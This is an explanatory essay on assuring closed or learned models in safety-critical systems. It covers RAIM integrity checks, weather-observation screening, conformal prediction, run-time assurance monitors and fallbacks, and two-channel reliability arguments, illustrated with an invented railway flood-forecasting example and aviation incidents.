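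Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a proof about a committed model doesn't show that the live service is running the same model. The railway avoids this problem for each forecast it checks by requiring the proof to match the signed forecast it received. For the forecasts it doesn't check, the supplier could run the model on attested hardware, which takes much less computation per forecast but requires the railway to trust the chip.

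None of this shows that the gauge was accurate. If debris jams it, the agency will sign the wrong level, and the supplier can still produce a valid proof of the resulting forecast. Detecting the error requires a separate check of whether the reading is plausible.

The data may also be accurate but unsuitable. The supplier could prove that it trained the model on a committed set of past floods, even if all of them happened on lowland rivers and Mill Bridge stands in a steep valley. A proof also doesn't make the approved version safe. The supplier can prove that version 7.2 ran correctly each time, even if it misses every flood caused by a sudden cloudburst. Liang and colleagues similarly warn against reading their own certificates as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or fitness for a particular use.

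## Checking inputs at the moment of use

A signature shows who sent a gauge reading, but not whether the reading is right. Before acting on the reading, a system can check it against other information about the same quantity, such as a second sensor or a recent forecast. The check takes a fraction of a second and needs no access to the source, so it also works on data from suppliers that no auditor has inspected.

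### How a receiver tests its satellites

A satellite navigation receiver in an aircraft measures its distance to each satellite from the time the signal took to arrive. It uses these distances to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites supply four equations, which a solution can fit exactly even if one of the distances is badly wrong. A fifth satellite adds a fifth equation, and a single position and clock error can fit all five only if the distances are consistent. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). According to *GPS Easy Suite II* (Borre, 2009), aircraft have used it since about 1990.

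Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, set out the calculation. The receiver first scales each measurement by its normal error, so that ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. The measurements z are then

z = Hx + v + f

where x holds the four unknowns, H describes the directions of the satellites, v is noise and f is a fault, which is zero when all is well. The receiver calculates the best-fitting solution x̂ and the leftover disagreement r:

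x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

r = z − Hx̂

When there is no fault, the sum of the squared entries of r follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of satellites. The receiver raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold that noise alone would rarely reach. If engineers accept one false alarm in 100,000 tests, the threshold is 19.5 for five satellites and 23.0 for six.

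With five satellites, an alarm doesn't show which one is faulty, because leaving out any one leaves four, and the receiver can always fit four exactly. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and test the remaining five, and only the group without the faulty satellite should pass. Joerger and Pervan explain that exclusion lets a pilot continue an approach instead of abandoning it, but adds the risk that the receiver excludes the wrong satellite.

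### The protection level

A small fault can pass the test, so the receiver also calculates a protection level. This is a limit that the position error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability, even if there is an undetected fault. In the form of RAIM described here,

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The slope g is the error a fault causes in the answer per unit of disagreement it produces. The receiver uses the largest slope among the satellites, because a fault in that satellite causes the most error for a given amount of disagreement. λ is the amount of disagreement at which the test's probability of missing a fault equals the permitted probability. The last term allows for ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the answer and k is a multiple set by the permitted risk.

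Suppose the railway averages two river gauges, each with a standard error of 2 cm. A fault of size f in one gauge moves the average by f/2 and leaves a disagreement of f/√2, so the slope is 0.71. If the railway accepts one false alarm in 1,000, the alarm sounds at a disagreement of 3.29 standard errors. If it also accepts missing one fault in 1,000, λ is 3.29 + 3.09 = 6.38. The average has a standard deviation of 0.71 standard errors, and k is 3.29 for noise that exceeds its limit once in 1,000 readings. The protection level is therefore

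0.71 × 6.38 + 3.29 × 0.71 ≈ 6.8 standard errors, or about 14 cm

A third gauge would reduce the error to about 9 cm. If the railway can tolerate an error of at most 10 cm, two gauges are not enough, even when they agree perfectly.

The alert limit is the largest tolerable error. *Advanced RAIM*, a Stanford textbook chapter, gives alert limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally for one type of satellite-guided approach to a runway. The chance that the error exceeds either limit without a warning within six seconds must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. When the protection level is higher than the alert limit, the crew can't use satellite guidance for that approach, even though the calculated position may be accurate.

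This target, like other very strict ones, can't be confirmed by observation because the events it limits are too rare. GPS World, a trade magazine, calculates that one event in 10 million approaches of 150 seconds each equals one in 47.5 years of continuous approaches. The protection level therefore depends on engineers' assumptions about noise and how often satellites fail.

### The same test on a neural network

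*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a camera system for landing aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in an image, and software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The check needs only the network's outputs, including its uncertainty estimate for each corner, so it would work with black-box access.

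| What the system works out | Unknowns | Needed to detect one fault | Needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and clock error from satellites | 4 | 5 satellites | 6 satellites |
| River level from gauges | 1 | 2 gauges | 3 gauges |
| Position and orientation from runway corners | 6 | 4 corners | 5 corners |

Each corner gives two numbers, its horizontal and vertical position in the image, so three corners are just enough for an exact fit. With four, the system can detect one misplaced corner. If the network mistook another line for the edge of the runway, it could misplace two corners at once, and four corners are too few to detect that. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues suggest also using other runway markings.

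The failure probabilities are harder to transfer. Decades of monitoring show how often navigation satellites fail, but there are no comparable records for neural networks that locate runway corners. The researchers assumed that the network fails on each corner independently and with the same probability. That is doubtful, since glare or a shadow could affect several corners in the same image. Until someone measures these failures, an airline shouldn't treat the resulting protection levels as equal to those for satellites.

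### Screening weather observations

Weather forecasters face a similar problem with thousands of stations, ships and aircraft that they don't control. ECMWF compares each observation with a forecast made a few hours earlier and rejects it if

(observation − forecast)² > α² × (σₒ² + σ_f²)

Here σₒ is the normal error of the observation, σ_f is the normal error of the forecast, and α is the number of combined errors by which the two may differ. Suppose a thermometer has an error of 0.3 °C and the forecast an error of 0.4 °C. The combined error is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 °C, so with α = 4 the check rejects any reading more than 2 °C from the forecast.

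Comparing an observation with the forecast doesn't show which of the two is wrong. If the forecast misses a violent storm, the best observations of that storm will differ most from the forecast.

When storm Lothar crossed northern France on 26 December 1999, the pressure at Rouen fell by almost 26 hPa in three hours. Ulbrich, Fink and colleagues (2001) report in *Three extreme storms over Europe in December 1999* that ECMWF's automatic check rejected extreme observations there and elsewhere. That month's three storms killed more than 130 people. The study did not examine whether the rejections affected any warnings.

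Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, measured how much the rejections mattered. The lowest pressure a station reported during Lothar was 962.4 hPa. ECMWF's later reconstruction of the storm, which used the old check, had a minimum of 978.0 hPa, 15.6 hPa too high. A more tolerant check lowered the minimum by only 1.1 hPa and a finer grid by another 2.6, so most of the gap evidently had other causes.

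The evidence is stronger for storm Martin, which arrived a day later. The old check rejected most pressure readings near its centre, although a manual analysis showed that all the French reports were correct. The reconstruction placed the storm too far east. With the new check, the reconstructed centre moved west, in good agreement with the observations, and the reconstructed storm was much deeper.

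ECMWF adopted the new check in September 2009. It reduces the weight of a surprising observation gradually instead of cutting it off. Let d be the gap between an observation and the forecast, in units of the observation's normal error, and let c be the gap at which the reduction begins. For any larger gap,

weight = (2cd − c²) ÷ d²

If c is 1, an observation 5 errors away keeps 36% of its normal weight, and one 10 errors away keeps 19%. ECMWF could then raise the limit for outright rejection from about 5 combined errors to about 15. In a six-week comparison in 2008, rejections of pressure readings from land stations fell from 0.58% (about 31,000) to 0.19% (about 10,000).

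Neighbouring stations also matter more under the new check. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010) explain in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* that when several surprising observations support each other, they pull the estimate of the weather towards them and gain weight as the estimate moves closer. A railway could treat river gauges the same way, because a sudden rise at one gauge may be a fault, but a rise at three gauges along the same river is probably a flood.

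Comparing a source with forecasts over weeks can reveal faults that a single reading would not. From March to May 2007, some Chinese aircraft mistakenly put a minus sign on temperatures above freezing. The errors formed a distinct group in the statistics. ECMWF keeps a list of consistently unreliable stations and ignores all their reports.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may also fail on an accurate input if its training data contained nothing similar. Engineers call such an input out of distribution and build detectors that measure how unusual each input is before the model's prediction takes effect.

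A simple detector learns how the inputs normally vary together. Suppose the river level at Mill Bridge and the level at a gauge upstream usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Let a and b be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations. The combined distance is

d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9ab + b²) ÷ (1 − 0.9²)

If both levels are 2 standard deviations above average, d² is 4.2, which is unremarkable. If debris has jammed the gauge at Mill Bridge and it reads 2 standard deviations below average while the upstream level is 2 above, d² is 80. For inputs that follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 13.8 only once in 1,000 cases, so the detector would flag the jammed gauge even though neither reading would look strange alone.

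For an image, the detector usually applies this kind of calculation to values inside the network, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how similar two images are. This requires more than black-box access. The railway can still run a detector on the gauge readings it sends to its supplier's closed model, but without the training data it can compare them only with its own past readings.

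An unusual input can be correct. A record flood would also get a high score from the detector, and if the railway discarded the reading, it would repeat the mistake of the 1999 storms. A high score should therefore make the railway more cautious, and never lead it to assume that the track is dry. An input can also look normal and be wrong. If the agency refits both gauges 30 cm higher and the software doesn't change, both readings will be wrong but will still rise and fall together.

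Detectors that learn from examples of known faults may also do much worse on kinds of fault they have not trained on. Goyal and colleagues found a similar weakness in the lie detectors they tested. An auditor should test a detector on kinds of fault that its developers never used, such as a frozen sensor if they trained it only on sensors that drift.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's predictions without looking inside the model. It works like this for river levels:

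1. The railway collects n past floods that the model did not train on.
2. It calculates how far the model's prediction was from the true level in each one.
3. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses it will accept.
4. It adds and subtracts that error from each new prediction.

With 99 floods and α = 0.1, the railway takes the 90th smallest error. If that is 25 cm and the model predicts 42.80 metres, the range is 42.55 to 43.05 metres. Since Mill Bridge floods at 43.00 metres, the railway should slow its trains even though the prediction is below that level.

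The range is guaranteed to contain the true level at least 90% of the time if the next flood is like the past ones. In that case, when the railway sorts the next flood's error together with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and for any distribution of errors, but a poor model produces a wide range.

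The 90% coverage depends on the assumption that the new case resembles the calibration cases. Mathematicians call this exchangeability, which means that the cases were equally likely to come in any order. Suppose blocked drains start to cause a fifth of floods, having caused none of the 99 past floods, and the range misses the true level in every flood they cause. Coverage then falls from 90% to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the railway could not detect the drop from the calculation.

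Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to floods on average, not to each type of flood. If 5% of floods are sudden cloudbursts and the range misses all of them, it can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering about 95% of the rest. Strict targets also require a lot of data. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, the railway needs at least 999 past floods, or 50 years of records.

One remedy is to widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success. Over a long period this brings the miss rate close to its target even when conditions change. But the method requires outcomes to be known soon after each prediction, and with 20 floods a year the adjustment could take years. It also can't protect the railway from the first flood of a new kind.

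Researchers have used conformal prediction on runway images too. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees don't account for specific faults, such as a misidentified corner, and aren't tied to an alert limit. RAIM accounts for such faults and uses an alert limit, but it needs assumptions about noise and fault rates that conformal prediction avoids.

### Three aircraft that acted on bad data

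Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false data from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing, made the nose appear far too high. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Ethiopian flight, the two readings diverged by nearly 60 degrees, so even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault. Boeing's revised software compares both readings and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because two readings aren't enough to tell which sensor is wrong.

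Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three units supplying angle-of-attack data, and its computers compared their values. On 7 October 2008, one unit began to send false spikes. When a value jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, Belgium's centre for monitoring solar activity, summarises the Australian investigators' finding that this logic failed when two spikes came about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers acted on the second spike and pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The design could handle a single spike but did not allow for two at that interval. Tests of an input check therefore have to vary the timing of faults as well as their size.

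In the third case, the error may have arisen after the sensors had taken their measurements. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the official account republished by NTSB Reports (2025). The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switch between two flight control computers, according to the initial notice in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*.

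Airbus concluded that radiation could corrupt data in one of these computers when it ran a recent software version. A single energetic particle can change a stored 0 to a 1. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that on 28 November 2025, European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. The usual fix was to return to the previous software version.

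The cause remains unconfirmed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report in January 2026, and its investigation was still open in August. The board describes the software design only as a possible contributing factor. Airbus referred to intense solar radiation, but SIDC found no solar particle storm that day and considers a cosmic ray more likely.

Aircraft computers normally survive such errors because several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one that differs. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, guesses that the new version included a function that the other channels did not cross-check. If he is right, checks on the sensors could not have prevented the upset, and the system would have had to compare the commands that the computers calculated.

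### When wrong sources agree

All these comparisons fail if the sources make the same error at the same time. If both of the railway's gauges read 30 cm too low, the difference between their readings is zero, and no threshold will detect the error.

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and held them at nearly the same angle. The computers used a voting system that would have handled one frozen sensor, but because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers rejected the third, which was working.

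Satellites can also fail together. The operators of a navigation system send all its satellites some of the same data, such as the orientation of the Earth. In the worst case, an error in these data shifts all the measured distances so that they fit a false position perfectly. *Advanced RAIM* reports two faults that affected several satellites at once in GLONASS, the Russian system. A receiver can guard against such faults by comparing systems run by different organisations, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. Aviation treats a simultaneous fault in two systems as unlikely enough to ignore.

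A source can corrupt the information used to check it. While ECMWF was testing its more tolerant check, an isolated station in Antarctica reported pressures that were consistently wrong by 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. At first the check rejected almost every report. Then the gap between the reports and the forecast narrowed slightly, and a few reports passed with low weights. These pulled the estimate of the weather towards the station's values, and the next forecast started from that estimate, so more reports passed.

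After five 12-hour cycles, the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards the false readings. A separate program that corrects steady errors then removed the rest of the gap, so the station and the forecast agreed even though the estimated pressure was about 9 hPa too low. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the problem only because they had a second run of the system for comparison. The railway can similarly check each gauge against a forecast that doesn't use that gauge.

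## Limiting the harm a wrong prediction can do

Input checks pass a wrong reading when every source reports it, and a model can make a wrong prediction even from a correct reading. Engineers can still limit the damage by restricting what the system does with the prediction. In run-time assurance, an unverified model proposes an action, and a simpler, verified monitor checks whether that action keeps the system inside a safe boundary. If it doesn't, a verified fallback takes over.

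On the invented railway, a vote of "no flood" is a proposal to run trains at full speed. The monitor could be a few lines of code that check this proposal by comparing the river level at Mill Bridge with a fixed limit, which requires no access to the supplier's closed model. If the river is above the limit, the fallback is to slow the trains.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. It has a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a safe controller that performs less well, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems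 with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that Simplex limits a learned controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions hold, without making the controller itself verifiable.

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269. The standards body ASTM International published it for drones in 2017 and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function when it is designed. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe how the parts work together:

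1. An input manager checks incoming data, so that unverified data don't reach the monitor directly.
2. The complex function, such as a machine-learning autopilot, issues a command.
3. The monitor watches the command, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
4. If either crosses a set threshold, a switch hands control to a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function.

When the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

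The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an error in the autopilot could cause a catastrophe, all three need Level A. The designers must also show that, in every condition in which the complex function operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid the complex function from operating in that condition. If ten flood-prone sites on the railway had no gauge, the railway would have to install gauges or stop relying on the models there.

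This arrangement suits components that can't be inspected. Nagarajan and colleagues say it lets an aircraft use, among other things, commercial software whose source code isn't available. It is also meant to let manufacturers update the complex function without repeating most of the certification. The railway's supplier could then replace version 7.2 of its model without changing the safety argument for the monitor. The railway would still have to check that the new version wasn't much worse, because every extra miss gives the monitor another chance to fail.

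### How early the monitor must act

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the boundary, because detection and recovery take time. Suppose the river at Mill Bridge can rise by 60 cm an hour, or 1 cm a minute, and the track floods at 43.00 metres. The gauges report every 15 minutes and a reading can take 10 minutes to arrive, so the river may rise 25 cm before the monitor notices. Warning drivers and slowing their trains takes another 15 minutes, or 15 cm. Two averaged gauges can also hide an error of about 14 cm. The monitor's limit must therefore be no higher than

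43.00 − 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.14 = 42.46 metres

If the river can rise twice as fast, the limit falls to 42.06 metres. With a lower limit, trains slow down more often for rises that never reach the track.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before the tests, they calculated the positions and headings from which each fallback controller could bring the robot back safely. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. On the robot, the monitor predicts the next position and, if no fallback could recover from there, switches to one before the robot reaches it. Each check took at most 4.13 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle.

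In an idealised simulation, the researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way in 4,000 runs. Looking one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot from straying more than 1 metre in any of them. They then injected faults while the real robot drove around circular tracks. The table combines the results for three sets of fallback controllers and three track curvatures.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
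|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A guarantee that held in simulation failed on the track because the real robot moved in ways the simplified equations left out. The three violations at 0.5 seconds all occurred when the robot had two fallback controllers to choose from, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to direct switches to the faster one. They also describe one unnecessary intervention, which followed an abrupt change in the planned path and lasted a single cycle.

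### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

The experiments with multiple programs showed that multiplying two systems' failure rates does not give the rate at which they fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that a different multiplication works when one of the parallel systems, or channels, is so simple that it may have no dangerous faults.

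The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it is free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. An assessor might reasonably believe its design is perfect, meaning it will never cause a dangerous failure however long it runs. Rushby explains that perfection is a stronger claim than correctness, because a program can correctly implement a wrong requirement.

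Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and let q be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
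3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its whole design, and it is the same for every demand. If p is already known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this demand.

It follows that

chance that both fail ≤ p × q

A hard flood makes both systems more likely to fail, so two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied in this way, but the flood doesn't affect whether B's design is perfect.

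The railway's vote misses 280 floods in a million, or about 3 in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the two together miss at most

0.0003 × 0.01 = 0.000003

or 3 floods in a million. That is about what the vote alone would have achieved if its three models failed independently.

Both inputs need evidence. Testing would take about 10,000 floods without a miss, or 500 years, to demonstrate the vote's miss rate. With 15 years of records covering 300 floods without a miss, the railway could claim only one miss in 100, which would make the combined figure one in 10,000.

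The evidence for the monitor would come mainly from proof, analysis and testing. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly verified channel, but they note that nobody had experience assessing such numbers. A single failure in testing would prove the monitor imperfect, and the railway would have to replace it. Proofs can also mislead because, as Rushby points out, anything follows from a formal specification that contradicts itself.

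The argument covers only design faults, so engineers have to account for hardware failures separately. It also assumes that the two channels share almost nothing. Aviation guidelines already allow a similar pairing, in which a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor together count as a Level A system.

### When doubts about both channels are linked

The multiplication is valid if p and q are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and a single discovery can change both beliefs. If the vote misses a flood in testing because its designers misunderstood how the track floods, the assessor should also worry that the monitor's designers made the same mistake.

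Suppose the assessor thinks two situations are equally likely. In the first, the designers understood floods well, so the vote misses 1 in 10,000 and the monitor is certainly perfect. In the second, they didn't, so the vote misses 5 in 10,000 and the monitor has a 2% chance of being imperfect. The averages are still 3 in 10,000 and 1%, but the bound is now

½ × 0 + ½ × 0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million instead of 3.

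Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability that some shared mistake defeats both channels:

chance that both fail ≤ C + p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. British nuclear assessors use the same figure as a limit on claims about common-cause failure. With that value, the railway's bound rises from 3 to 13 in a million. Cutting the chance that the monitor is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the bound only to 10.3 in a million, so the railway would gain more by looking for shared mistakes.

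Another method is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the vote misses no more than 3 floods in 10,000, and 90% confident that the monitor's chance of imperfection is below 1%, they can be 85% confident that the combination misses no more than 3 floods in a million. The method works even if the two doubts are linked, but it leaves a 15% chance that the true miss rate is higher and doesn't limit how much higher.

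A shared sensor can matter more than either kind of doubt. If the monitor reads the same gauge as two of the models, and that gauge sticks in one flood in 10,000, the bound on missed floods rises from 3 to 103 per million, even if the monitor's code has no errors.

### Tests in the air and on the road

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested run-time assurance on a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, continuously checks whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, could still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup instead of switching abruptly. It leaves the pilot's commands unchanged when the aircraft is well within its limits.

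In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method works on a full-scale aircraft, but weaker evidence that it works with closed AI models, because the controller under supervision was a person and five flights are too few to establish a low failure rate.

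*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a self-driving car whose driving model failed to notice an obstacle. A separate monitor used a laser scanner and a simple geometric method that is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a certain height at each distance. The distance at which detection is guaranteed determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The researchers compared an earlier monitor, whose only response is a full stop, with a new version that also identifies which lane an obstacle is in, running each case ten times.

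| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the earlier monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the new monitor | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both monitors prevented every collision. The obstacle in the next lane posed no direct danger, but the earlier monitor still stopped the car in nine of ten runs. The new monitor stopped it in three runs, when the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane. In the other seven, it only released the throttle, and the route took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. The simulation ended whenever the car stopped, so a real car might have continued after a delay.

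The new monitor gets its lane information from the driving model, although safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues proved that the original guarantee still holds if that information comes from a function independent of the one being monitored. The monitor must not use output from an earlier step that feeds the monitored function, because one fault could then make both fail. If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the new design can be riskier than the earlier one. The guarantees also assume working sensors and stationary obstacles, so these tests are weak evidence of how the design would handle a pedestrian stepping into the road.

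### Bad sensors and hazards without a simple boundary

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) examined what happens when the monitor and the model receive the same bad data. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, each with a learned policy that adjusted its speed to stay at least 100 metres from the others. False satellite positions made dangerous encounters look safe.

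One study compared two safeguards for an aircraft collision-avoidance policy, both of which first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation compatible with the readings. The first checked the policy's commands against a hand-written safety rule and overrode those that failed, which made almost no difference. The second gave the policy the worst-case positions and let it choose the response, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. A fixed rule can evidently do worse than a model that has learned to avoid collisions. However, the second safeguard relies on that unverified model to respond well, so it can't provide the guarantee that a verified fallback does.

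Some hazards have no boundary that a simple monitor can check. A short program can compare an aircraft's height with the terrain, but it can't check whether tomorrow's storm forecast is right, because that would take another forecasting model. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related gap in vehicle monitors, which mainly check for collisions and road boundaries, not whether the vehicle can still finish its journey with the resources it has left. A vehicle can take a series of detours that each pass these checks and still run out of battery.

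Even a simple boundary may not match the hazard. A cloudburst can flood the track from the hillside while the river stays low. A river monitor that is working correctly would then report a level below its limit. If cloudbursts cause all the floods that the vote misses, the monitor will catch none of them, and the railway will still miss 280 floods in a million instead of 3. A water sensor beside the rails would detect these floods but give less warning.

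### Fallbacks and false alarms

On 12 May 1997, a monitor's fallback made an emergency worse on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300. Littlewood and Rushby describe how the monitor, as its designers had specified, treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast as the pilots tried to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

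Stopping a car in a fast lane with traffic close behind can be dangerous. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that brakes as a last resort when it can find no verified manoeuvre, but this braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a verified manoeuvre. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. This fallback is acceptable only because the drone flies over unpopulated land.

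Holding a doubtful public flood warning until someone confirms it can lead to deaths, even though it seems cautious. The railway has an easier choice because slowing a train is usually safe, but stopping it completely could leave it on an embankment that the flood is washing away.

False alarms tempt staff to ignore a monitor or switch it off. The railway's vote misses a flood about once every 180 years. If the monitor slows trains unnecessarily ten times a year, staff will see about 1,800 needless delays for every flood that only the monitor catches, and they could easily conclude that it is useless.

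Designers may also suppress warnings to avoid false alarms. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate system monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

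### People as monitors

Many systems rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In one of Nagarajan and colleagues' examples, a pilot is the second fallback for a machine-learning autopilot and can disconnect it or take the controls. A person can notice hazards that no designer listed, such as water pouring down a hillside.

But people are not very reliable monitors. Bishop suggests that human intervention under stress may reduce dangerous failures only about tenfold, compared with at most a hundredfold for a second program of different design. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate, not a measured rate of catching bad advice. If human monitoring reduced the missed floods from the railway's vote tenfold, 28 in a million would remain.

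The railway also couldn't expect a controller to check every prediction. Its 200 gauges produce 19,200 readings a day, and spending ten seconds on the prediction from each would take 53 hours. The vote misses a flood so rarely that most controllers would never see it happen in their careers. They would have good reason to trust the vote and no practice in recognising when it was wrong.

Controllers need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. On the Cambrian Coast line, the signallers' check failed because their display depended on the software that had stopped working.

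Sometimes it makes more sense for the machine to monitor the person. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, which is one reason the F-16's ground collision avoidance system acts without their input.

On the railway, the monitor could slow the trains first and leave a controller to decide when to restore full speed. A slow decision would then delay trains instead of putting them at risk. The controller could still restore full speed too soon during a real flood, so they should first confirm that the track is clear, using a camera at the bridge or a report from someone there.

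## How transport regulators approve systems they cannot fully inspect

Monitors and fallbacks limit what a closed model can do, but a regulator still has to decide whether the whole system may carry passengers. Aviation authorities mainly control how a company develops each component. They set objectives that become stricter as the possible harm increases, and check that the company met them. The United Nations rules for driverless cars leave more of the method to the manufacturer, which has to argue in a safety case that the car is safe, open its organisation to auditors and report what happens on the road.

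Aviation and road regulation overlap, since aircraft makers also assess the whole aircraft and report incidents. The two approaches differ most when nobody can explain a component's behaviour. An aviation authority then wants more evidence about how the component came to behave that way. A road authority wants a convincing argument about the car and lets the manufacturer choose much of the evidence.

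### Why a trained model breaks the chain of requirements

Developers of conventional aircraft software divide each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. An auditor can then trace requirements to code to find missing functions, and trace code back to requirements to find any that might do something nobody wanted. For the more critical software, tests must also execute every line.

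The railway's flood monitor would easily pass this kind of audit. One line of its code slows trains when the river rises above 42.46 metres, and an auditor can trace that line to a requirement and the threshold to a calculation.

Suppose a neural network with 7,800 parameters does the job instead. Its code does little more than multiply and add, and the same lines run for every input, so one test on a dry day could execute all of them. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and no requirement determines whether one of them should be 0.37 or 0.41. The auditor can trace the code to a requirement to run the network, but can't trace a missed flood to a particular line of code, parameter or requirement.

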